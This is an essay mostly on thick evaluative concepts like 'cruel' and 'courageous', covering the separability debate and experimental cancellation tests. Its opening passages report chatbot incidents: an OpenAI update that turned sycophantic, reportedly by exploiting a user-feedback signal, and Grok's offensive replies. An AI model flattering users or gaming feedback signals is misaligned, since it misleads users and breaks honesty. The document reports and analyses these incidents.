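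Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, accepts most of this account. He stresses that OpenAI had released new model weights, not only a new prompt, and suspects that the feedback signal was too easy for the model to exploit. OpenAI says only that the changes "may have played a part". It didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would be needed to find out.

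The update passed its tests because they didn't measure sycophancy. The small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, perhaps because it flattered them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this "the wrong call". The testers had noticed the change in manner before anyone measured the change in conduct, so a strange tone may be worth investigating even when every score is good.

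OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old model the next day. It said the new prompt was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly, but gave no figures for how well it worked. Because the old model returned within about a day, the public record can't show whether "warmly yet honestly" would have been enough. Controlled tests of prompts that ask for both warmth and firmness give better evidence.

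### Why did similar wording turn out differently?

Both companies had told their chatbots to match the user's tone. xAI counted its instruction among the causes of Grok's behavior, while OpenAI concluded that its own was not at fault. The setting may explain the difference, since most ChatGPT users talk to it alone, while Grok was replying in public threads where extremists could set the tone for everybody. Grok's permission to offend may also have mattered, or one of the companies may be wrong about its own product. To find out, someone would have to give both models the same conversations, with and without the tone instruction, and publish the replies.

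These incidents are also weak evidence of how often a bold or playful manner leads to trouble, because companies have no reason to write post-mortems about witty chatbots that behave well, and journalists have no reason to report on them. Even OpenAI had several personalities, and it investigated Nerdy because of the goblins.

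## Can the description in an evaluative word be separated from the evaluation?

Someone who calls a remark rude describes it as disrespectful and also criticises it. Separability is the claim that one can, at least in principle, split a thick concept such as rudeness into a descriptive part and an evaluative part. Philosophers have argued about this claim since the 1950s, largely because many theories of ethics assume a sharp line between facts and values, and thick concepts seem to involve both.

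### Foot and Hare on "rude"

In 1958 Philippa Foot used the word "rude" to argue against the idea, usually traced to Hume, that purely factual statements never entail an evaluation. She thought it would be inconsistent to accept that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect but deny that it is rude. Since calling a remark rude condemns it, a factual description seems to entail a condemnation through the meanings of the words alone.

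Foot's main target was R. M. Hare, who held that evaluative words commend, condemn or prescribe rather than state facts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare replied by applying the same inference to an ethnic insult. If Foot were right, accepting that a man is a native of Germany would commit us to calling him a "Kraut", and so to despising him. It doesn't, because we can call him a German instead. English has no neutral equivalent of "rude", but Hare thought we could make one by saying the word in a certain tone of voice or putting it in scare quotes.

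The reply also works for words that aren't insults. We can accept that a dance is an overt sexual display without thinking it bad in any way, so we may decline to call it "lewd". Foot answered this kind of argument by pointing out that somebody who hates the word "prune" can insist on "dried plum", but the fruit is still a prune. Hare had shown that speakers can avoid a word and the attitude that comes with it, but this doesn't show that the word would be false of the thing.

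Hare's reply relied on a two-component analysis of thick words, which *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* attributes to both him and Charles Stevenson. In outline:

$$\text{thick word} = \text{description } D \; + \; \text{approval or disapproval of things for being } D$$

On this analysis, the description alone determines the word's extension, the set of things it correctly applies to, and the evaluation only adds an attitude towards those things. This fits "Kraut" well, since people who disagree about whether to despise Germans can still agree about who is German. It is much less obvious that "courageous" or "cruel" works the same way.

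### McDowell's outsider

John McDowell gave the best-known argument against the two-component analysis in 1981, in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following". He imagined a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who wants to learn the word for it. McDowell allowed that the outsider could succeed without sharing the community's admiration for virtuous people. He doubted that she could always succeed "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration". Philosophers call this the disentangling argument, and it goes roughly like this:

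1. If a thick concept consists of a description that fixes its extension and an added evaluation, then someone who grasped only the description could learn to apply the word correctly to new cases.
2. For at least some thick words, nobody could do this without understanding the word's evaluative point.
3. Those concepts therefore don't consist of such a description and an added evaluation.

The first premise is that if a word's description determines what the word applies to, someone could predict its use without understanding the evaluation. For example, a person who has never heard of anti-German feeling can find out who is German, and so know whom a bigot would call a "Kraut". If "chaste" worked like this, someone who didn't know why a community valued sexual restraint could still predict which new cases its members would call chaste.

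The second premise is the controversial one. In an example from Tsu's *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2012), an elderly man in colourful costume dances in front of his even older parents, and Chinese observers see an act of filial piety. A foreigner might watch several such dances and work out what they have in common, yet still have no idea why anyone would call them pious. Presumably he would also fail to recognise the next act of filial piety if it involved no dancing. McDowell's point is about what is possible in principle, so a richer vocabulary for costumes and dances wouldn't help.

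Hare accepted the first premise and rejected the second. He thought an outsider could notice how the new cases resembled the old ones and use that resemblance to classify further cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the neutral concept she would be using "des-chaste". It applies to exactly the same things as "chaste" but expresses no approval. One might object that we can only explain des-chaste by putting "chaste" in scare quotes, so anyone who grasps it already grasps "chaste", but there might be another way to learn it.

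Neither philosopher tested this on actual outsiders, so the second premise rests on how plausible readers find it. Many find it plausible, including some who think the argument fails for other reasons.

### Williams on knowledge and thick concepts

In the book that introduced the phrase "thick concept", Bernard Williams adopted McDowell's argument. He added that even an anthropologist who rejects a community's values has to "grasp imaginatively" the point of its words before she can follow their use.

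Williams described thick concepts as both guided by the world and action-guiding, which also explains why he thought they could yield knowledge. If a friend warns you that leaving now would be cowardly, you may learn something about the situation that you had missed, and that gives you a reason to stay. Williams thought that no one could give expert advice of this kind using thin words such as "wrong". Hardly anyone would accept that abortion is wrong because a professor whose reasoning they couldn't follow had concluded that it was.

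He concluded from this that reflection can destroy knowledge. In a very traditional society, people might use only thick concepts and never ask whether their customs are good. They may know that certain acts fall under those concepts. If they start to see their way of life as one option among many, they may stop using the concepts and so lose the knowledge they expressed with them. Critics reply that people who reject a tradition might keep its concepts but stop caring about them, or use a former word of praise as a criticism. If so, the original evaluation wasn't essential to the concept.

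Even if a concept is both guided by the world and action-guiding, its description might still be separable from its evaluation. Hare could say that the description responds to the world and the attached attitude guides action. Williams needs McDowell's argument to rule out this account.

### What do cruel acts have in common?

The shapelessness thesis holds that the things a thick word applies to have nothing in common that anyone could state without evaluation. If that is true, McDowell's second premise is easy to explain, because an outsider looking for a neutral pattern would have none to find.

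"Cruel" is a good test case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* discusses Margaret Little's examples of cruelty, which range from kicking a dog to mocking someone who is easily hurt or forgetting to send a friend a party invitation. All of these cause pain, but so does a spinal tap, and the doctor who performs one isn't cruel. Hilary Putnam made a similar point about surgeons before anaesthesia. He also argued that cruelty doesn't require felt pain, since someone could corrupt a gifted young person to ruin their talent without the victim ever suffering.

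Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, think a better definition can handle these cases. Because cruelty concerns motives, they first define a cruel person as someone who causes great pain out of a desire for the pain itself or with indifference to it. This excludes the surgeons. They then replace "pain" with something broader, such as "evil", meaning anything bad for the victim, so that the ruined talent counts. Forgetting the invitation also counts if the host forgot because he didn't care, but perhaps not if he was ill that week.

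This definition is plausible, and it says what cruel acts have in common. But applying it requires knowing what is bad for people, and whether an unfulfilled talent is a misfortune, for example, is itself an evaluative question. Elstein and Hurka have therefore shown how one might define "cruel" with simpler concepts, but not that cruel acts share a feature one could state in purely descriptive terms, so shapelessness may be true even if "cruel" is separable.

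The things a word applies to can share a nature that isn't part of the word's meaning. For example, people used the word "water" for centuries before anyone knew about H2O. To show that cruelty is shapeless, one therefore also has to rule out a hidden nature shared by all cruel things. Our failure to define "cruelty" in neutral terms is only weak evidence that there is no such nature.

The difficulty of defining "cruel" without using the concept of cruelty may not have much to do with evaluation. It may be just as hard to say what all pains, in all creatures that feel them, have in common without using the concept of pain, and most philosophers count "painful" as descriptive. If a descriptive word can be this hard to define, the fact that "cruel" is too doesn't show that an evaluation unites the things we call cruel.

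### Blackburn and Gibbard

As expressivists, Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard think that moral judgements express attitudes or commitments instead of reporting moral facts. This gives them an obvious motive for separating description from evaluation, but they do it in different ways.

Blackburn denies that most supposedly thick words contain a fixed evaluation. "Frugal" is normally praise, but it is a criticism of someone whose job is to entertain guests. If the attitude can change while the word still describes the same behaviour, the attitude looks more like something speakers add than part of the concept. An opponent can answer that the word is always positive and that a speaker who uses it as a criticism means something beyond the word's own meaning, as sarcastic people often do.

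Blackburn also argues that we need separability to criticise thick concepts. His example is "cute" as some people use it of adult women, where it combines a description (an infantile, unthreatening appearance) with admiration or desire. He says that to object to this attitude, we must be able to distinguish the appearance from the admiration. That seems right, but inseparabilists can probably accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an inseparabilist can agree that "cute" always implies something about an infantile appearance, while denying that this is all it describes. She can then say that an infantile appearance in a grown woman never deserves that kind of admiration.

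Gibbard, by contrast, treats the evaluation as part of the word's meaning. On his account, to call an act "lewd" is roughly to say that it goes beyond certain limits on sexual display, and that going beyond those limits warrants a particular feeling of shocked censure towards the person. We can tell from the description that beating one's wife, however wicked, isn't lewd, because it isn't a sexual display. But the description doesn't specify how much display is too much, and people who use the word disagree about that because they disagree about what warrants censure.

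Gibbard can therefore grant that an outsider who didn't understand the censure in "lewd" couldn't follow how the word is used. But he identifies this feeling of censure as the one that goes with finding something lewd. If we can't pick out that feeling without already understanding "lewd", it is doubtful that he has separated the word into independent descriptive and evaluative parts.

### How can a definition leave room for evaluation?

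Elstein and Hurka drop the special feeling but keep the idea of an incomplete description. They accept McDowell's claim that we can't tell what an interesting thick word applies to without evaluating. They object that he considered only the crudest kind of definition, in which the description is complete and the evaluation is added to it. They offer two alternatives.

The first suits a word like "just", as applied to the way a society distributes things. One can write its form as:

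$$T(x) \leftrightarrow G(x) \wedge \exists P \, [\, A(P) \wedge P(x) \wedge M(P) \,]$$

Here $T(x)$ means that the thick word applies to $x$, and $G(x)$ means that $x$ is good. The rest means that $x$ has some property $P$ that meets two conditions. $A(P)$ means that $P$ belongs to a general type that the word specifies, and $M(P)$ means that $P$ makes anything that has it good. For "just", the type consists of properties that a distribution has as a distribution, such as being equal or matching people's merits.

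The definition doesn't specify which of these properties makes a distribution good. An egalitarian thinks it is equality, while someone else thinks it is reward according to merit. They mean the same thing by "just" but disagree about what is just, and people having such arguments normally see them that way. If the definition had included a complete description of a good distribution, each of them would have a different concept. The definition still rules out some uses. For example, helping a stranger may be generous but isn't distributively just.

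"Selfish" can work the same way. Suppose I choose 10 units of happiness for myself over 11 for others. A strict impartialist will call the choice selfish. Someone who thinks people may give their own happiness some extra weight will disagree, but may still call it selfish to choose 10 for oneself over 1,000 for others. They both agree on the facts and on what the word means.

The second kind of definition, for virtues and vices, includes another evaluation in the description. A courageous act is one that is good because the agent accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods that outweigh the harm. The Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous because preserving Greek civilisation was worth more than their lives. A man who refuses a robber's demand for "a nickel or your life" also risks death, but we call him foolhardy. Similarly, persisting with a project shows integrity only if the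 project is good enough. It would be strange to praise the integrity of a man who kept collecting beer mats while Nazism rose around him.

To apply these words, we need to know which goals are worth pursuing, and we can't learn that from a neutral description. But these evaluations are all thin, meaning they concern only what is good, bad or better, so Elstein and Hurka can separate description from evaluation while agreeing that the evaluation affects what the words apply to.

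Jonathan Dancy had already objected to this sort of proposal when Gibbard made it. He didn't understand how a word could have "not enough" descriptive meaning, because any amount would be enough for some word. Elstein and Hurka agree, but reply that this doesn't undermine their proposal, because the descriptive part of "just" picks out every distribution, fair or not, rather than only the just ones.

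A more serious objection is that we may not be able to tell whether a goal is good in the way that matters for courage until we have made judgements about courage. Elstein and Hurka concede that judgements about virtues can be evidence about what is good, but they think that what is good explains what is virtuous. On their view, the Spartans' stand was courageous because Greece was worth saving. They also find it odd that, if the objection were right, someone could know that a goal was worth dying for and still have no idea whether it was worth sticking to, because courage and integrity would involve separate kinds of goodness. This is a strong reply to anyone who accepts definitions of this form, but some philosophers would reject the form.

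Two other accounts also keep the description and the evaluation separate. Stephan Burton suggests that a selfish act is bad because of some particular instance of putting oneself first. Whether an instance counts depends on details that aren't part of the word's meaning, such as whether two or seven other people lose out. It is unclear how we would know which details matter without relying on our understanding of "selfish". Brent Kyle treats thick concepts as thin ones with something filled in, as when "Chuck is ready" means that he is ready for work. "Kind" might mean good to someone as an end, and "courageous" might mean true to a good cause despite risk. This definition of "courageous" also fits many reckless acts, though Kyle intends it only as a rough sketch.

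All these proposals deny that separability requires a neutral description with the same extension as the thick word. The reverse is possible as well. Someone could hold that "chaste" is inseparable and that its extension nevertheless happens to match that of a neutral description, as "water" matches "H2O". The disentangling argument would then count against her too. So there are four possible positions:

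| | Some neutral description has the same extension | No neutral description has the same extension |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is separable | Hare | Burton, Elstein and Hurka, Kyle |
| The concept is inseparable | Consistent, but unusual | Williams, Dancy, Kirchin, Roberts |

McDowell's argument, if it works, rules out the left-hand column. It gives no reason to prefer the bottom row to the top.

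### Must there be a pattern for learners to find?

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that shapelessness can't be right about either thick or thin words. They start from how descriptive facts change our moral judgements. We hear that somebody broke a promise and think it was wrong. Then we learn that breaking it saved a life and change our minds, and we change them back when we learn that it also led to many deaths.

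As Tsu reports the argument, we learn a word such as "cruel" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases. The best explanation is that the examples share a pattern that we have picked up. If cruel acts were a random collection, no number of examples would teach us to recognize new ones.

The pattern need not be simple. Wittgenstein said that games have no one thing in common, only overlapping resemblances. Suppose that the first and second of four games share a feature $F_1$, the second and third share $F_2$, and the third and fourth share $F_3$. No single feature belongs to all four, but each has $F_1$ or $F_2$ or $F_3$. Jackson, Pettit and Smith count this as a pattern. It is more useful than a list of the four games, because someone who had learned it could use it to judge whether a fifth activity is a game.

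They also argue that words apply to things because of how those things are, which is why we expect people to apply them consistently. If someone opposes contraception as unnatural, we ask why he doesn't object to spectacles. If the acts we call cruel had no descriptive pattern in common, we would be very unlikely to agree about them as often as we do.

Tsu collects several answers in defense of shapelessness. Jay Garfield argues that a pattern would have to be fairly simple for creatures like us to learn it, so somebody should have stated it by now. This underestimates how much we can learn without being able to state it. Most people speak grammatically but couldn't write down more than a few of the rules.

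Other answers come from research on how people use concepts. In Eleanor Rosch's experiments, people took longer to recognise that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, which suggests that they compare things with typical examples and don't check for a feature that all birds share. John Horty explains our ability to use concepts by rules with exceptions, such as that birds fly unless they are penguins. These theories show that we can learn a word without finding one feature common to everything it applies to. But resemblance to a typical case is still a regularity, and so is a rule with exceptions. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could say that these are the sort of complex pattern they had in mind.

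Tsu adds the example of jade. The word covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different structures and chemical compositions, and we apply it to both without trouble. This shows that a word can cover things with no deep unity. But with only two minerals to learn, the example doesn't show that anyone could learn a word whose instances had no pattern at all.

McDowell's own view suggests a better answer. He thinks learners succeed because they share a form of life with their teachers, including a sense of what is funny, outrageous or a rebuke. Any finite set of examples fits countless patterns. A child who winces at the same things as her parents will probably pick out the intended pattern, while an outsider with different reactions may choose another that also fits the examples and go wrong on later cases.

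If that's right, a descriptive pattern might exist even though only people with the right reactions could find it. Jackson, Pettit and Smith would have refuted shapelessness, but McDowell's second premise could still be true of human learners. It would not be true in principle, because a sufficiently clever observer could find the pattern without sharing or understanding the reactions. She might study the reactions and predict them as a meteorologist predicts rain. It is hard to say whether she would then count as understanding the word's evaluative point, and McDowell's thought experiment doesn't settle it.

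### What would an inseparable concept be like?

People who deny that "cruel" is a description plus an evaluation need to explain how it is both descriptive and evaluative. They can explain the descriptive side fairly easily by saying that thick words have descriptive implications (a selfish act must involve putting oneself first) without having a separate descriptive part, but the evaluative side has proved harder to explain.

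Dancy answers that evaluative concepts matter to action in their own right. Nearby water gives you a reason to do something only if, say, you are thirsty or want to swim, whereas the fact that an act would be courageous needs no such further explanation. Competent users of an evaluative concept also know what sort of difference it can make, for example that rudeness is usually out of place but occasionally called for. Dancy's answer depends on a disputed theory of reasons, however. Williams himself held that we have a reason to act only if the act connects with our own motives, and on that view courage also gives us a reason only if we have a relevant motive.

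Simon Kirchin holds that a thick concept has only one element, which is both evaluative and descriptive. The concept can be evaluative even when the speaker expresses nothing positive or negative, which explains how "rude" can still be an evaluative word in a sentence that doesn't criticise anybody. But if evaluation doesn't have to be for or against something, it is hard to say what it is. Kirchin accepts that even "contorted" and "similar" might count as evaluative, which many people will take as a sign that the category is too wide.

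Debbie Roberts starts from properties instead of words. A concept is evaluative if it ascribes an evaluative property, and she gives three marks of such a property:

- It has an intrinsic link to human concerns.
- Many different underlying features can bring it about, and none of them is necessary.
- Those features don't guarantee it unless further conditions hold.

Cruelty seems to have all three marks, but so does evolutionary fitness. Biologists care about it, many different traits can produce it, and no trait guarantees it in every environment. Fitness in this sense isn't evaluative, so having all three marks isn't enough to make a concept evaluative.

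Edward Harcourt and Alan Thomas compare thick concepts to colours. Red is a way of being coloured, but we can't define it as "coloured" plus something else. Brutality may be a way of being bad in the same sense. The comparison is attractive because it shows how a specific concept could include a general one without being a compound. But an act can be both selfish and brutal, while nothing can be both red and yellow all over. Some thick words, such as "rude", also don't seem to apply only to bad things, whereas everything red must be coloured.

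### Where does the argument stand?

The disentangling argument does not prove that description and evaluation are inseparable. Pekka Väyrynen reaches this conclusion in his January 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry because defenders of separability can deny that any neutral description picks out exactly the things a thick word applies to. The argument does create a problem for Hare's simple analysis. To resist it, Hare has to say that outsiders could follow the use of words like "chaste" from neutral resemblances alone, and nobody has found the neutral descriptions that would make this convincing.

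The positive case for separability is less complete. Elstein and Hurka claim only to have answered one argument, and they call their definitions sketches. Critics can find a counterexample to almost any particular definition, but this is only weak evidence against separability, since philosophers also struggle to define "knowledge" and "game". Separability is also the simpler view, because it explains a large number of thick words with a few thin ones and ordinary descriptions. Inseparabilists have to add a new kind of concept for each word, and they haven't yet agreed on what makes these concepts evaluative.

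Most people on both sides also assume that the evaluation belongs to the word's meaning, which some philosophers of language deny.

### What if we kept the description and dropped the evaluation?

The views differ on what happens when someone tries to use a thick word as a pure description. Elstein and Hurka describe an employee who sacrifices her career in a symbolic protest against something her company has done, knowing that the protest will change nothing. They use the case to show how people who agree about the facts can disagree about courage. Those who think symbolic acts are valuable in themselves may call her courageous, and those who care only about results will call her foolhardy.

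Hare would expect a neutral version of "courageous" to work. Someone who had watched a community use the word could say whether its members would apply it to the employee, leaving out only the praise. On Blackburn's view too, the description should be separable from the praise, since the praise was never a fixed part of it.

Elstein and Hurka would expect the neutral word to apply to too much. Without any judgement about which goals are worth the risk, "courageous" would mean something like "accepting harm for the sake of a goal". That covers the employee and the Spartans, but also the man who dies for a nickel. Without any evaluation, "just" would cover every distribution. But someone who gave up only the overall praise, and still judged which goods outweighed which harms, could pick out the same acts as before without commending them.

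McDowell and Williams would expect someone who uses an evaluative word neutrally either to misapply it in new cases or to rely on the community's point of view, if only in imagination. A historian who writes about chastity without valuing it would be relying on that point of view. Kirchin would add that the historian is still evaluating, even though she neither approves nor disapproves.

Errors in new cases would therefore count against Hare, but they wouldn't decide between the inseparabilists and Elstein and Hurka, who all expect them. On Elstein and Hurka's view, telling the outsider which goals the community considers good, and how good, should be enough to correct the errors, but the inseparabilists think she could know all of that and still misapply the word until she understood what its users saw in the people they called courageous.

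## Is the evaluation in a word's meaning or in how people use it?

One way to test whether a thick word's meaning includes an evaluation is to see whether a speaker can take the evaluation back. Suppose someone says, "That was cruel, but I don't mean it was bad in any way." If this is a contradiction, like "She's a widow, but I don't mean that her spouse died", then badness is presumably part of what "cruel" means. If it is only an odd thing to say, the badness may come from how people use the word.

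This cancellation test comes from Paul Grice's work on how speakers convey more than they literally say. If we invite Ann to a party and she replies that she has to work, we conclude that she isn't coming. Grice called this kind of suggestion a conversational implicature. Ann can cancel it by adding that she may still come, and she won't have contradicted herself.

### The case for meaning

On the semantic view, the evaluation is part of what a sentence containing a thick word states, so someone who calls an act cruel states, among other things, that it is bad in some way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the most widely accepted view. Its main support is that it sounds wrong to apply a thick word and flatly deny the evaluation. If one person says it was courageous of Sue to stand up to a racist on the bus, it is very odd for another to reply, "Sure, courageous—and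 not good in any way for it." The semantic view would explain the oddness because it implies that the reply contradicts itself.

Some words, such as Blackburn's example "frugal", can be positive in one context and negative in another, which looks like a problem for the view that evaluation is part of a word's meaning. Even "cruel" may shift, since Hare imagined someone for whom the cruelty of an act was "just what made it such fun". Defenders of the view can treat such uses like sarcasm. Alternatively, Jonathan Dancy suggests that the word may be evaluative by meaning, while the context determines whether the evaluation is positive or negative.

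Phrases like "too tidy" are weaker evidence of a shift than they seem, because "too" makes even a purely descriptive word like "loud" a criticism.

Hare thought that the description in a thick word is more firmly attached than the evaluation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with free-market enthusiasts who start to use "selfish" as praise. We would still understand them, but not if they used the word for generous acts. With "good", the evaluation is more firmly attached. We would understand a man who called torture good, but we would suspect a mistake if he used "good" to condemn kindness.

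### Words that people refuse to use

Some people object to a thick word because they reject the values that go with it. An atheist may object to "blasphemous", and someone who sees nothing good in sexual restraint may object to "chaste". People who object to "chaste" will avoid saying that Isolde is chaste. More surprisingly, they will also avoid saying that she isn't chaste, asking whether she is, or saying that if she is chaste, so is Tristan.

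None of those sentences states that Isolde is chaste, so they shouldn't convey approval if the approval were simply part of what "chaste" means. Asking whether Isolde is a widow, for example, doesn't imply that her spouse has died. When a suggestion survives in questions, denials and conditionals, as background assumptions typically do, linguists call this projection. Someone who asks "Do you regret joining the party?" assumes that you joined, and so does someone who says "You don't regret joining the party."

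Pekka Väyrynen builds on this evidence in his 2013 book *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty*. He argues that the evaluation is normally in the background of what a speaker says and arises from conversation. We all know that people who call others chaste mostly approve of chastity, so we assume that the next person who uses the word does too. When a speaker calls Isolde chaste, her main point is that Isolde shows a certain kind of restraint, and this can be true even if there is nothing good about that restraint.

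Väyrynen's other evidence is that speakers can set the evaluation aside indirectly. In an example from Matti Eklund, someone says the carnival was fun but wasn't lewd, and that she hopes it will be lewd next year. This sounds coherent, but it shouldn't if part of what "lewd" means is that something is bad. A defender of the semantic view has to say that the speaker isn't using the word literally, or that the remark is less coherent than it sounds.

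Brent Kyle defends the semantic view against the evidence from "chaste". "Isolde isn't chaste" tends to suggest that she is unchaste, just as "he isn't happy" tends to suggest that he is unhappy, and someone who rejects the whole idea of chastity won't want to suggest that she is either chaste or unchaste. Questions and conditionals treat it as possible that Isolde is chaste. If the semantic view is right, a person who thinks restraint is never good in this way should think that nobody is chaste, and so has a reason to avoid those sentences too. Kyle's account works for these sentences, but it needs two explanations where Väyrynen needs one, and it doesn't explain the carnival example.

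Väyrynen compares the evaluation to an assumption that speakers take for granted. He doesn't treat it as an ordinary conversational implicature, since he agrees that direct denials sound bad. This makes his view harder to test, because it predicts the same reaction to "cruel, but not bad in any way" as the semantic view does. The two views differ on indirect cases like the carnival, and Väyrynen concedes in the encyclopedia that people may not share his intuitions about them.

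His view also allows some evaluation in the meaning. He can accept Elstein and Hurka's claim that nobody can apply "courageous" without judging which goals are worth a risk. He denies only that the overall praise is part of the meaning. So the disentangling argument could be right that outsiders need to evaluate, even if the approval we hear in the word comes from use.

### What do ordinary speakers say?

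Philosophers relied on their own intuitions until Willemsen and Reuter (2020), in *Separability and the Effect of Valence*, gave the test to members of the public. For a larger study, *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive* (Willemsen and Reuter, 2021), they recruited 868 English speakers online, explained what a contradiction is, and kept the 779 who got at least one of two practice questions right. Each participant read several sentences in which a speaker said something and then took part of it back, and rated whether she had contradicted herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes).

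Twelve of the words were thick. The positive ones were "compassionate", "courageous", "friendly", "generous", "honest" and "virtuous", and the negative ones were "cowardly", "cruel", "manipulative", "rude", "selfish" and "vicious".

| What the speaker takes back | Example | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| A suggestion that depends on the situation | The chocolate is good value, but I'm not saying we should buy it | 2.70 |
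| A suggestion that the wording usually carries | Zoe ate some of the cookies, but I'm not saying she left any | 3.04 |
| Praise of behaviour | Amy's behaviour was friendly, but I'm not saying anything positive about it | 5.98 |
| Praise of character | Amy is friendly, but I'm not saying anything positive about her | 6.22 |
| Criticism of character | Amy is rude, but I'm not saying anything negative about her | 7.21 |
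| Criticism of behaviour | Amy's behaviour was rude, but I'm not saying anything negative about it | 7.29 |
| Part of a word's meaning | This is a couch, but I'm not saying it's furniture | 7.33 |

If the evaluation were an ordinary implicature, the thick words should have scored about 3. They scored more than twice that, which is strong evidence against the simplest pragmatic view. The negative words scored about as high as sentences that contradict a word's meaning, while the positive words scored somewhat lower. Willemsen and Reuter call this difference the polarity effect, and no theory of thick concepts had predicted it.

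Ratings varied a good deal from word to word. For behaviour, "cruel" had the highest rating of the thick words (8.05), "honest" the lowest (5.12) and "courageous" the second lowest (5.38). "Cowardly" and "friendly" were almost the same, at 6.45 and 6.44. The comparison sentences varied too. "This is a lake, but I'm not saying it consists of water" scored only 6.10, so a rating of around 6 doesn't prove that something is missing from a word's meaning.

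Willemsen and Reuter think the results favour the semantic view. Väyrynen replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that they tested only direct denials, which should sound bad on his own view too. He seems to be right. Bianca Cepollaro argues more generally, in her commentary on Willemsen's *Metaethics and Experimental Philosophy*, that each side can explain results that seem to count against it. Someone who holds the semantic view can say that people read the sentences non-literally to avoid a contradiction. Someone who holds a pragmatic view can say that the evaluation accompanies the word so routinely that people struggle to ignore it.

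The test also has a problem. Baumgartner, Willemsen and Reuter (2022), in *The polarity effect of evaluative language*, found the same difference between "good" and "bad". "Good" means almost nothing apart from praise, so if people partly accept "good, but I'm not saying anything positive", their ratings must reflect something besides the word's meaning. It is therefore risky to draw conclusions from a gap of about a point between thick words.

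People are far more willing to separate a criticism from advice. Willemsen describes a study with Judith Martens in which a speaker said that Jim had done something cruel, but that she wasn't saying he should have acted differently. For every thick word they tried, ratings for this kind of sentence fell below the middle of the scale, and they were even lower than the ratings for implicatures. So it seems a speaker can call an act cruel without telling anyone what to do, although Williams called thick concepts action-guiding.

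### Why is praise easier to take back than criticism?

Willemsen and Reuter's 2020 study found that positive words were stronger than negative ones. People rated friendly or honest behaviour as more strongly good (8.1 out of 9) than rude or cruel behaviour was bad (7.1). Social norms looked like a more promising explanation than the strength of the words. People agreed more firmly that a speaker who didn't mean the evaluation should have avoided the word when it was negative (6.9) than when it was positive (5.8). An unintended accusation can do more harm than an unintended compliment because it can damage someone's reputation.

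Another possibility is that we can easily think of honesty or courage that does harm, such as a tactless truth, but not of cruelty that does good. Willemsen and Reuter tried to rule this out by asking how natural it sounds to call an act "courageous, but good" or "rude, but bad". The sentences with positive words sounded more natural (3.81 versus 2.71), and Willemsen and Reuter concluded that harmful examples weren't the reason. But "courageous, but good" makes sense only if courage might have been bad, so the result could equally support the explanation they rejected. In the 2021 study, people also took about a second longer to rate the positive words, as they might if they were trying to think of harmful examples.

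Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, propose that positive words have a neutral use. We expect everyone to be minimally honest and friendly, so we can call someone friendly to report that he met this standard, without praising him. We don't expect a minimum level of cruelty, so "cruel" has no such use. Willemsen and colleagues gave 700 people one sentence each, in which the speaker said she meant the word "in a fully neutral way". Ratings for positive thick words averaged 4.90, but few people chose the middle of the scale, and the most common ratings were 1 and 9.

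The researchers take this split as evidence that positive words have two uses. It could also reflect two kinds of participant, those who let a speaker decide what she means and those who don't. Since each person rated only one sentence, we can't tell which explanation is right. A further experiment with 505 people gives the researchers' idea more direct support. In the scenario, Eric says good morning to a colleague, Andrew, who either just returns the greeting or also smiles and wishes him luck with his presentation. When another colleague called Andrew's behaviour friendly, people were much more likely to hear the word as neutral if he had only returned the greeting.

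This explains "friendly" and "honest" well but "courageous" poorly. We don't expect ordinary people to be courageous, so by this explanation the praise in "courageous" should be hard to take back, but it was easier to take back than the praise in "friendly". A more likely reason is that people can be courageous in a bad cause. Someone who calls a bank robber courageous may not want to praise anything else about him.

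All these experiments tested English moral words. According to the 2024 paper, nobody yet knows whether the polarity effect extends to words about taste, intellect or skill, which are closer to most words in style instructions.

### Evidence from how people write

Written English gives some evidence about words outside morality. Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen (2023), in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, guessed that writers use "truly" and "really" to stress an evaluation, so that "truly honest" should be more common than "truly sunny". They counted both phrases for 45 adjectives in a large collection of American English and gave each adjective a score:

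$$eval(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_x}{\bar{t}} + \frac{r_x}{\bar{r}}\right)$$

Here $t_x$ is the number of times "truly" comes before the adjective $x$ per thousand uses of that adjective, and $r_x$ is the same figure for "really". The averages over all adjectives are $\bar{t} = 0.836$ and $\bar{r} = 5.60$. "Courageous" follows "truly" 2.74 times per thousand uses and "really" 4.22 times, which gives it a score of 2.02.

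Moral thick words scored 0.99 on average, and non-moral thick words, such as "funny" and "boring", scored 1.75. Descriptive words scored 0.22, and pleasant or unpleasant words like "sunny" and "empty" scored 0.25. Using the score alone, a statistical model correctly sorted 39 of 43 adjectives into evaluative and non-evaluative, after the researchers left out "awful" and "disgusting" because their scores were so high. The method therefore distinguishes thick words from words that merely have nice associations fairly well, though the researchers had used their own intuitions to decide which words were thick.

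However, the score doesn't measure how firmly an evaluation is attached to a word. "Cruel" scored 0.56 and the model classed it as non-evaluative, although its criticism was the hardest to take back in the cancellation test. "Courageous" scored 2.02 and "reckless" only 0.58, but this is little evidence that "reckless" is a milder judgement. The score probably reflects how often writers want to emphasise an evaluation, and they rarely need to insist that something was truly cruel.

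### Witty

No published experiment appears to have used the cancellation test on "witty", "bold" or "edgy". Apart from Aristotle's remarks, the analysis of these words is therefore based on how sentences sound, and other English speakers may disagree about some of them.

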